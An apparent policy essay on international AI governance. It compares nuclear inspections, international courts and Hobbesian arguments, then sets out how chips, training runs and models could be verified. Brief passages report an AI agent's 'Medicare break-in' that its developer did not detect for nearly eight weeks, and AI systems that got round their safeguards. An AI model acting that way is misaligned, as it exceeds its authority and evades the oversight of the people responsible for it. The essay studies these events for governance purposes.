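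Later evidence mostly vindicated the inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The IAEA had come close to the same conclusion about the nuclear programme in February 1999, when it reported no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of material for a bomb. American and British leaders had treated gaps in Iraq's records as signs of hidden weapons, but many of the gaps probably meant only that records were missing.

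Without inspectors, Iraq would probably have kept more weapons, or other countries would have bombed it more often. Six weeks of bombing in 1991 missed much of its nuclear programme, which inspectors then uncovered. Al-Hakam, a biological weapons factory, also survived the war, and UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996.

### The IAEA and Iran

Iran has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. Western governments have long doubted this. The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites, ask questions and publish what it finds. Its board of 35 governments can declare a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself can do almost nothing to punish a country.

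On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran called the vote political and said it would open another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect on 2 July. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias and said his reporting had prepared the way for the attack.

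The board voted a day before the war, but Israel could not have prepared such an attack in a day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. President Trump's two-month deadline for a nuclear deal with Iran had also just run out. The vote may have affected when Israel attacked or made the attack easier to defend abroad, but the public record does not show that Israel would otherwise have held back. In 2007, Israel had bombed a reactor in Syria that the IAEA did not know about.

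The vote also probably wasn't the only reason Iran stopped cooperating. Iran had been cutting back the IAEA's access since 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and parliament suspended cooperation only after the bombing.

The dispute about evidence has since worsened. In November 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its uranium without delay (Radio Farda, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025.

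When inspectors last accounted for it, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is now. In its report of 13 November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that being unable to check is not the same as finding a breach. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has also reported facts that help Iran, telling the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites.

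Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not return to the nuclear sites that had been hit until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the International Atomic Energy Agency of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. Even an honest inspector cannot fully answer this objection, because an accurate report on what survived could help an attacker choose the next targets. A government that feared sabotage might object to accurate reports on its AI data centres for the same reason.

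Without the IAEA, other governments would have had to rely on spies and satellites, and would probably have disagreed more about how much uranium Iran had. They would also have had no neutral way to check Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its main commitments. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 because he disliked its terms, not because inspectors had found a breach.

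### China and the South China Sea ruling

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, within a dashed line on its maps. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef where Filipinos also fish. In January 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. The convention lets one member take another to binding arbitration over many disputes. But the tribunal could not decide who owned an island, and China had used its right under the convention to exclude disputes about sea boundaries.

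China argued that the case was really about ownership and boundaries, and refused to take part. Like the ICJ, the tribunal could rule on its own jurisdiction. Its five arbitrators treated a Chinese position paper as China's defence and decided in 2015 that they could hear several of the Philippine claims. China's argument had some basis, because the rights that come with a reef matter most to whoever owns it, but the tribunal could classify a reef without deciding who owned it.

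Chinese officials also called the tribunal biased. Under the convention, each country may name one arbitrator, and the two countries choose the other three together. Since China would not take part, Shunji Yanai, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, filled the four remaining places. Yanai is Japanese, and China has an island dispute with Japan. But his nationality is weak evidence of bias, because he was following the convention and China had given up its chance to choose.

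In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources throughout the area inside the line. China declared the ruling null and void. Relations then improved for a time under Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines twelve days before the ruling. He set it aside and sought Chinese investment, and within months Filipinos were fishing near Scarborough Shoal again. Under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., Chinese coast guard ships have repeatedly used water cannon on Philippine boats. Relations improved and later worsened after the same ruling, so the ruling alone doesn't explain either change.

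China took Scarborough Shoal before the Philippines filed its case, so it would very likely control the shoal today even if there had been no tribunal. China started building large artificial islands nearby after the filing, and the case may have sped up the construction, but there is no clear proof. The ruling has been useful to other countries, such as Indonesia, which cited it in 2020 when it rejected China's claims.

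### Libya and Chad accept a ruling

By contrast, an ICJ ruling settled a territorial dispute between Libya and Chad. Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert in northern Chad, since 1973, and the two countries had fought over the region. After a ceasefire in 1987, they agreed to take the dispute to the court if they could not resolve it themselves. In February 1994 the judges decided for Chad by 16 votes to 1, relying on a 1955 treaty between Libya and France, then the colonial power in Chad. Libya had withdrawn its troops by the end of May, and UN observers confirmed the withdrawal.

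The ruling settled the boundary, but it was not the only reason for the peace. Chad had already won the main battles in 1987, and Libya, under UN sanctions over the bombing of an airliner, had reasons to repair its reputation. Both governments had consented, the treaty was fairly clear, and observers could easily see whether the soldiers had gone. Without the court, Libya might have stayed in the strip for years, with or without more fighting.

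### Which new disputes the cases support

| New dispute | WTO | Iraq | Iran | South China Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The United States rejects rulings on national security | Minor | Minor | China's main objection |
| Bias | Little support in the loss rates | Partly true: American spies used the teams | Alleged, not shown | Alleged, weak evidence |
| Evidence | A complaint about reviewing facts | Missing records of weapons | Uranium traces, then missing uranium | Minor |
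| Overreach | The main American objection | Spying went beyond the mandate, without UNSCOM's approval | Minor | Hard to separate from jurisdiction |
| Refusal to comply | Blocked judges and appeals into the void | Repeated, until inspectors left in 1998 | Since July 2025 | Complete |

Parties refused to comply in all four cases, but this supports the objection less than it seems to, because much of the conduct had started before the third party became involved. China held Scarborough Shoal both before and after the tribunal's ruling, so the tribunal added a complaint about non-compliance to an existing dispute. The American veto on judges is stronger evidence for the objection, because the United States could not have blocked appointments if the court had not existed.

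Disputes involving the two courts were mostly about their powers, while those involving the two inspectorates were mostly about facts and spying. An AI body that both inspected and judged developers could expect both kinds. Overreach was the main complaint only at the Appellate Body, which had the most automatic power of the four and decided case after case under the same treaties. Its example shows that a complaint of overreach can disable a court even when many other members want to keep it, though one example cannot show that powerful courts usually overreach.

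Governments in these cases often accused the court or inspectors of bias, but only the accusation in the Iraq case has strong evidence behind it. Governments have a reason to make this accusation when they expect to lose, though the Iraq case shows that it may still be true.

None of the cases produced the endless series of judges described in the regress argument. Instead, the disputes ended up without a judge whom both sides would obey, which is also a real failure. The United States stopped the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body rather than asking for a court above it. The disputes with Iraq and Iran went to the Security Council, but some of its most powerful members eventually used force without waiting for its agreement.

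### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People remember these cases because something went wrong. Suppose a hundred disputes go to third parties and ten end badly. If newspapers cover all ten failures but only nine of the ninety successes, readers may conclude that third parties fail more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Cases that cause little controversy are easy to miss. The IAEA has inspection agreements with more than 180 countries, and most of them never become front-page news. Many WTO disputes end in talks before any panel rules. Okonjo-Iweala said in March 2026 that over the previous two years members had let five panel rulings stand without appeal and had resolved eight other disputes themselves. A list of successes would also be biased, because governments choose which cases to submit.

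The average dispute may also be a poor guide to AI, because the hardest test for an AI body would be a finding against a leading American or Chinese developer, and both governments have shown that they can defy a court. Still, neither has left the system altogether. At a meeting in April 2026, the United States again refused to fill the Appellate Body, but it also presented addendum 269 of its status report on an old ruling about Japanese steel, with which it had still not fully complied (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*).

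## Where does the comparison with a state break down?

A government can imprison a shoplifter who rejects a court's verdict, but the United States and China have both rejected international rulings and continued as before. Yet supporters and opponents of an international AI body both reason from the relationship between governments and individuals. Supporters say that people need a common authority to keep the peace, and opponents borrow Hobbes's and Locke's warnings about kings. Both assume that states are enough like individuals for these arguments to apply to them.

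### The domestic analogy

As an argument, the domestic analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Individuals without a common government live in insecurity, and need a government to escape it.
2. States stand to one another as those individuals do.
3. So states need a common government.

Hedley Bull's *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) examined this argument to criticise it. Suganami's *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* (1986) quotes Bull's definition of the argument, which holds that states, like people, need to "stand in awe of a common power in order to live in peace". Applied to AI, the argument would be that Washington and Beijing, like two armed neighbours in a town without police, need an authority that can make rules for both and punish either.

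The first premise is open to doubt, because the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model keep a seller honest without any police. Even if the premise is true, the argument requires states to be in the same position as individuals, and Hobbes himself thought they were not.

### Why Hobbes left states without a government

Chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* describes life without a common power. People are roughly equal in that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a plot or with the help of friends. Nobody is safe, so everyone has a reason to attack first. Farming and trade stop because people can't count on keeping what they produce.

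Hobbes then offers kings as evidence that people behave like this. Kings point their weapons at each other like gladiators, build forts on their borders and send spies. But he adds that this hostility does not make their subjects miserable, because kings protect their subjects' work. A farmer behind a line of forts can plant wheat and expect to harvest it without guarding the field himself, as he would have to with no government.

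Hobbes never proposed a government over kings. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, suggests that this was consistent with his argument for the state, because people form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. An AI system that escaped everyone's control might come close to being such an enemy, and the leaders who called for an international body in September 2026 cited systems that had got round their safeguards. But so far the American and Chinese governments have worried at least as much about each other as about losing control of AI.

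Bull also points out that states could not remove the danger by disarming completely. Each would keep a police force to maintain order at home, and the country with the largest one would then frighten its neighbours. The problem is worse with AI, because a government that gave up military AI would still want data centres for its hospitals, banks and tax offices, and it could use the same chips for military purposes.

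Hobbes wanted an all-powerful ruler within each state, but between states he recommended something much weaker, closer to the ICJ than to a world government. As Bull summarises his advice, states that remain in anarchy should seek peace, keep their agreements, give mediators safe passage and be willing to take their disputes to arbitration. They have to follow these rules only when it is safe to do so, which it often is not.

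### Three differences between states and people

Bull argued in his essays and in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states are harder to destroy than people. He cites Spinoza's remark that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a state can post guards who take turns. He also cites the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war is always a series of blows, with time between them to reconsider, and that a defeated country may recover.

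States are also much less equal in strength than people are. Hobbes's war of everyone against everyone depends on the weak being able to kill the strong, but Belgium could never have conquered Germany. Bull considers this inequality a basic condition of order among states. A few great powers can settle many questions between themselves, and most other countries have to accept the result, so there is order, though it is often unfair.

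Finally, states already have rules. They exchange ambassadors, sign treaties, trade and join organisations, and mostly behave as if the rules bind them. Bull called this a society without a government, and thought Locke's state of nature described it better than Hobbes's. In *The Anarchical Society* he added that even inside a country, people obey the law from habit and shared interest as well as from fear.

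These differences show that states can manage without a common government better than individuals can, but not that states manage well. Bull's own description allows for wars, and Belgians had little reason to find anarchy tolerable when Germany invaded in 1914.

### Would AI make states as vulnerable as people?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious objection to Bull's argument. One attack could destroy a country, leaving no time to reconsider between blows, and a small country with a few warheads could devastate a large one. If such weapons spread widely, states would be in something like the position of Hobbes's individuals.

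The spread matters because each additional country with a weapon of this kind is another that might use it. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of using it, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one uses it within fifty years is then about 10% if two countries have it and about 63% if twenty do.

Bull accepted that the reply had force but noted that nuclear weapons had not led states to form a world government. Fear of retaliation had made the nuclear powers more cautious, and many people thought this had made anarchy more tolerable. He was writing in 1981, and the absence of nuclear war over the previous 36 years might have been due partly to luck as well as caution.

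To have the same effect, AI would have to let one country destroy or disarm another before the other could respond. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid does not do that, because engineers can restart the grid and a submarine at sea can still launch its missiles. No public evidence shows that AI can defeat a nuclear power in a single attack. It might contribute to such an attack in future, for example by helping to find the submarines or design a disease.

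AI might also produce a defeat that is slow but just as final. If each model helps to build a better one, the leading country could pull further ahead with every generation until its rival cannot catch up. Clausewitz's pauses would still exist after each new model, but the rival could use them to reconsider only if it knew what the model could do. This makes information about new models more valuable, though a government with that information might decide that it has to attack soon.

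Deterrence may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation does not stop an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes. Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to blame, and in the Medicare case Australia knew only because OpenAI told it.

AI could make states more equal or less. As long as a few companies in two countries build the best models, it makes states less equal, and so further from Hobbes's conditions. But a thief can copy a finished model in far less time than a country needs to enrich uranium, and anybody can copy a model that its developer has published. If such models could cause mass deaths, weak states and even small groups could threaten strong states, as the weak threaten the strong in Hobbes.

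So AI could make the second premise more true than it was in Bull's time, though how much more depends on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Even then, the argument would support only as much authority as the danger requires. If the danger comes from copied models, states need common rules for guarding them, and they could agree on those rules without sharing a government for everything else.

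### Four powers that an AI body would lack

A government has powers over its citizens that no international body has over its members. Four of these powers matter most for AI.

| What a state has | What an AI body would have instead | Jobs that would need the state's power |
|---|---|---|
| A near-monopoly of force | Customs officers, police and armies that belong to its members | Enforcing rules against a government that resists |
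| Taxes | Contributions that members can withhold | Building frontier AI jointly |
| Courts that can try an unwilling defendant | Jurisdiction over states that have accepted it by treaty | Settling disputes that one side wants to avoid |
| A public that accepts its authority | Trust in its member governments and its own record | Giving orders that are costly to obey |

States still hold nearly all of the world's armed force, as Bull noted. An AI body would not need soldiers to publish a report or inspect a data centre that had invited it in. It could also punish some breaches without soldiers, if customs officers in the chip-making countries stopped shipments to the offender. That would fail against a country that makes enough advanced chips of its own. Other countries could only offer it incentives, put economic pressure on it or threaten it with war, which could easily do more harm than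 the data centre in dispute.

**Taxes.** The UN depends on payments from its members. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the UN can't seize the money as a state can seize unpaid taxes. An inspectorate could probably run on such payments, since 500 employees at a total cost of $200,000 each would require $100 million a year. A joint laboratory for training frontier models would need many billions, and one large member could stop its work by leaving.

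A treaty can also give an organisation its own income. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, collected a levy directly from coal and steel producers. If companies spent $500 billion a year on data centres, a levy of 0.02% would pay for the 500 inspectors. Governments would still have to collect it or let the organisation do so, and the companies that paid it might expect favours in return.

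Unlike a citizen, a government usually has to consent before an international court can hear a case against it. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction, and it has attached exceptions. In an AI treaty, members could consent in advance to cases on narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran a required test. That would guarantee a hearing, but the losing government could still ignore the ruling, as China did in the South China Sea case.

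States rely on a public acceptance that international institutions mostly lack. A driver who voted against the mayor still pays her parking fines because she accepts that the city can issue them, and the city could not force every driver to pay. Few Americans or Chinese would accept the same authority from an international office in Geneva or Shanghai. A scientific panel can do its job if readers believe its reports, but a body that orders a company to stop training a model needs the company's fellow citizens to accept the order even when they lose jobs or a lead over a rival.

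Most of the seven jobs described earlier therefore do not require a state. A body can assess the science, convene governments and set standards with a modest budget and a reputation for competence. To verify compliance, it also needs access, which members can grant by treaty. The full powers of a state matter when the body has to overrule a powerful government that refuses to cooperate.

This weakens the case against a modest body as well as the case for a strong one. Hobbes's endless series of judges, Locke's lions and Kant's fear of a world despotism all concern rulers who can force people to obey, and a modest body could not do that.

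### Are AI companies like states?

Some writers think states are no longer the only relevant powers. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the world was entering a "technopolar moment". In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised this as the claim that a few very large technology companies have enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from governments. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) connects later versions of this claim to the central role of private companies in AI.

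If Bremmer is right, a treaty among governments might leave out some of the parties that matter most. The companies do resemble states in some ways. They set rules for more users than most countries have citizens, and governments negotiate with them. They also know things about frontier models that most governments don't.

Comparisons of size are less persuasive. *Digital Sovereigns*, a master's thesis (Bollerman, 2025), compares the stock-market value of technology companies with the yearly output of countries and finds that only a few countries rank above the largest firms. But a company's market value is the price of owning it, including all the profits investors expect in future, while a country's gross domestic product is what it produces in one year. This is like comparing the price of one family's house with another family's salary. A company worth $3 trillion might add $200 billion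 a year to the economy in wages and profits, which would make it comparable to a country with that output, still large but not a great power.

The companies also have no territory. *Is Big Tech its own country?*, in The Week, concludes "Not really" and mentions their lack of borders. Every data centre stands on some government's land and depends on that government's power grid, courts and police. Bollerman writes that Amazon tried to buy an extra 180 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for a data centre next door. The plant agreed, but other parties objected, and the deal became a regulatory dispute. A sovereign state would not normally need a foreign regulator's permission to use a power plant inside its own borders.

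No AI company has powers like those of the East India Company, which collected taxes in Bengal from 1765 and had an army of about 200,000 men by 1803. Even with a state's powers, the East India Company held its charter from Britain, and the British government took over its rule of India in 1858.

Companies also differ from states in court. A customer can sue a company without its consent, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents, fine it or seize its property. A foreign government is usually immune from such lawsuits, with exceptions such as commercial dealings. AI companies are therefore already under a common power in the countries that host them, so in Hobbes's terms they are subjects of those governments and not in a state of nature with them.

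Unlike people living under one state, AI companies answer to several governments with different interests. A company can move its next data centre to a country with weaker rules, and a small country may want the investment too much to bargain hard. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines the "sovereign AI" projects that the chip company NVIDIA promotes to governments, in which the company provides computing infrastructure and the country provides land and resources. The paper warns that the country may then have little say over how, or for what purpose, its territory is used to produce AI. Host governments and companies can depend on each other, and the balance varies by country.

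Bremmer has changed the emphasis of his argument. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* introduces his 2025 follow-up, whose subtitle refers to a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power. Such a fusion would cause an international body more trouble than a company acting alone. A government can punish a company that breaks a rule against its wishes, but it is likely to defend a company that its army or economy depends on. If it does, an inspector's complaint about one model becomes a dispute with a nuclear power.

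### Are AI systems political actors?

*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet at Harvard (2026), argues that some AI systems have themselves become a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which sits where it likes while others make room. The paper criticises policymakers for treating AI only as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure.

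Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count something as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. This is a claim about how AI functions, not a claim that it is conscious or deserves rights. If a fraud-detection system flags a customer and the bank freezes her account, for example, she has to respond much as she would to a letter from an official. They compare this with the history of corporations, which the law came to treat as actors for practical reasons, not because anyone thought they had souls.

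The test may be too easy to pass. Drivers arrange their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as a decision and cannot easily avoid it, but nobody calls a traffic light an actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues answer that people hand over discretion to AI, not just processing. An engineer chose the traffic light's timing, but no engineer chose in advance how a language model would handle each new case. This difference is real and grows as AI agents take on longer tasks, but it still leaves three problems for anyone who wants to treat an AI system like a state or a company.

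#### Copying

States and registered companies are easy to count, but AI systems are harder, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If fifty companies each run twenty copies of one model, and each company gives its copies different instructions, that could count as one actor, fifty or a thousand. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI systems, unlike markets, have identifiable boundaries, such as their algorithms, training data and the setting in which they operate. But if the setting is part of the boundary, a company creates a new actor every time it opens a new account.

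The number of AI systems would matter if they had votes, seats or debts. It matters less for judging their influence, since a thousand copies that all reject the same kind of job applicant have a large effect whether they count as one system or a thousand. Companies can also multiply by creating subsidiaries, and registration helps the law keep track of them. Registration could help with AI too, but it would not make an AI system vulnerable in the way Hobbes's argument requires. His individuals submit to a ruler because each has only one life and fears losing it, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves the others running.

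#### Legal responsibility

A state can owe compensation and a company can pay a fine, but an AI system normally owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. When the Australian parliament investigated the Medicare break-in, it questioned OpenAI's executives about the agent.

Legislators could change this, as they did when they let companies own property and be sued. But a developer might then let a system that cannot pay damages take the blame, as a dishonest haulier might put each lorry into a separate company with no money. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not try to settle who should pay, but they mention making the companies that use AI liable, and schemes that compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Either could work without treating the system as a legal person.

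#### Control by developers

People can switch an AI system off, as some examples in *The Digital Gorilla* show. Amazon dropped a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In 2020 the British government abandoned an algorithm that had given lower exam grades to students from disadvantaged schools. Neither Amazon nor the government had to negotiate with the software, as they would have had to with a trade union or a foreign government.

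Control can be weaker in practice than on paper. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, a British system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and the government paused only parts of it in response to public criticism. Staff had come to rely on the system. OpenAI could have stopped its agent at any moment during the Medicare break-in, but that power was of little use because the company did not know for almost eight weeks what the agent had done.

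AI systems can be copied and bear no legal responsibility, which are good reasons not to give them a seat or a vote in an international body, or to assign them blame. Developers' control makes AI systems much less like states, so the likeness grows whenever that control fails. For now, an international body would do better to hold companies and governments responsible for AI systems while monitoring the systems' behaviour directly.

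The remedies in *The Digital Gorilla* also depend on the powers of a state. They include oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, human overrides in high-stakes decisions, and a ban on using AI for some decisions, such as criminal sentences. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes liberal democracies. For the world as a whole, they suggest treaties, standards bodies and several overlapping centres of authority. An international inspector who wanted a company's records would probably need a national court to order their release.

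### What the comparisons still teach

States may need common rules for AI even if the analogy between states and people is weak. Harm from AI crosses borders and racing to develop it discourages caution, whether or not states are like people.

Hobbes's explanation of why people quarrel is also more useful here than the solution he proposed for individuals. He names three causes: competition for gain, "diffidence" (mistrust) and glory. In AI, companies want revenue, governments fear what their rivals may be building, and both want to be first. An inspector can reduce the mistrust but can do very little about a government that wants the lead for its own sake, and might even encourage that government by confirming that it could take the lead.

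The comparison between companies and states is useful because it shows that companies need to take part in negotiations. Governments cannot write workable rules without the companies' technical knowledge, and a treaty that does not account for a company's power over its own government may fail when that government has to act against the company. But companies are subject to national law, so states can bind them through courts and licences without asking them to sign a treaty as equals.

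Comparing AI systems to political actors draws attention to the behavior of the systems themselves, which rules for companies could miss. A company can follow every procedure and still release an agent that does something nobody intended. Rules therefore also have to cover systems in operation, for example by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, review those records quickly and be able to stop every copy of an agent.

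## Could AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's safeguards, which are checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors largely weigh, count and seal things, so an AI version would need something they could count or seal, and a reason to think that counting it would reveal a broken promise.

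### How nuclear safeguards work

A country under full safeguards must declare its nuclear material. Each facility lists what it holds by type, quantity, form and location, and reports any changes since the last list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA then calculates a material balance by comparing the declared figures with inspectors' measurements.

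Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it. The agency has to judge when a gap is too large for ordinary error to explain. It focuses mainly on a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, and according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, the goal is to detect the loss of that much within a month.

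Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent it. Inspectors make routine and special visits, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises. They also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which a laboratory can test for traces of undeclared work. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites as evidence that layered checks catch cheating in practice. Its other example, Iran's undeclared enrichment, is weaker because an Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed the site before inspectors saw it.

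That tip shows why the agency also collects information from outside its inspections, such as satellite images, trade data, news reports and tips from governments. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts compare this information with the declarations and the inspection results. A country that lies in its declaration also has to keep the other sources from contradicting it.

The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country about once a year and reports it to its board. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. It applied safeguards in 190 states that year and reached a conclusion for 175 of them. The other 15 had an outdated agreement that was meant for countries with little nuclear material and limits what the agency can check. Even a mature inspectorate depends on countries giving it access, as the agency's trouble with Iran showed.

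### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Most proposals for AI inspections would track chips as nuclear inspectors track uranium, because frontier models need thousands of chips. The table pairs each step of a nuclear inspection with its closest AI counterpart.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | State of the methods in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the material | Registry of advanced chips | Needs engineering, but no new science |
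| Balance the accounts | Records of training runs, with spot checks | Still in research |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in data centres; meters built into chips | Cameras work now; built-in meters may need 5.5 to 8 years |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres | Possible now, with permission |
| Dust samples | Tests of models | Possible now if the developer cooperates |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones |
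| Report to the board | Report to member governments | No such body exists |

A chip registry could start at the factory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three make the fast memory they need, and one manufactures almost all of the chips themselves. The registry would give each chip a number and record every sale, move and scrapping. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500, it should have 11,500, and an inspector can count them exactly, unlike nuclear material, some of which gets stuck in a plant's pipes.

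Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings housing only about 15%. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources, so an agency that could demand records would probably do better. Krawec nevertheless thinks compulsory hardware lists are unlikely soon, because no international body can demand them.

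Of the possible checks, site visits could begin soonest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and suggests that checks on exported chips could be a trial for later AI agreements. Video inspections would be less intrusive, but the camera operator could leave things out of view unless the inspector directs the tour.

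Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the weakest step. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with about 10,000 top-end chips, but much smaller ones look like ordinary buildings, and a government might manage to hide a larger one. Their size estimate rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. Still, hidden sites will probably get harder to find, because better algorithms let developers train a given model with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret buildings.

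### Checking what the chips did

Highly enriched uranium is a concern wherever it is found, because it is most of what is needed to make a bomb. A room full of chips could be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and an inspector who only counts the chips cannot tell which.

One answer is to account for the chips' time as well as their number. Ten thousand chips running for 60 days provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If reliable records account for 14.3 million of them, the remaining 100,000 are too few for a large training run. To let inspectors check the records, a developer would save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals. An inspector could then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy.

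An inspector would not have to repeat every recorded interval. If 5% of the records are false, and repeating an interval always exposes a false record, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. But she needs computers to run the checks. The developer will not put its model on hers, and she has no reason to trust the developer's. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

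Other methods monitor the chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a design, that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, for later checks against the developer's account. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current in an NVIDIA H200 chip during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was hidden inside work labelled as ordinary use. This is the right kind of test, but a real inspectorate would have to do the same across thousands of chips whose owner might not want it to succeed.

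*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise what they are doing, so this result, too, may not hold when the owner is hostile rather than cooperative.

Chips could also keep their own records. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Governments can require such features while only a few factories make advanced chips, but Ansari thinks this advantage could fade as early as 2032. If so, governments might lose the power to require the best instruments just as they became available.

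A separate device attached to existing chips might be quicker. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years. In April 2026, Ansari found nobody had built or physically attacked a device of this type. Ansari's finding is a reason to treat all these timetables as optimistic, though it doesn't disprove the two-year estimate, which assumed that somebody would do the work.

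Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. Inspectors could also examine a random sample for damage, so the chips would work like nuclear seals.

People can provide some of the evidence that instruments cannot. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews comparatively ready to use, although nobody knows how many violations they would reveal. A secret training run may need hundreds of engineers, any of whom could report it, but an authoritarian government can make reporting very dangerous. Krawec suggests starting with something even simpler, a public database of model releases, research papers, incidents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA's analysts use. Researchers could build it without government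 permission.

### Testing the models

Records can show that a developer trained a particular model, but not that the model is safe. To establish that, an inspector has to test the model, and she needs to know that the developer has not substituted a weaker version.

A chip feature called Confidential Computing may help. The developer supplies the model and the inspector supplies questions, both encrypted. The chip runs only a program that both have approved, and each side sees only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They doubt that existing versions would withstand a determined attacker. Ansari adds that the versions on current AI chips cannot cover work spread over many chips.

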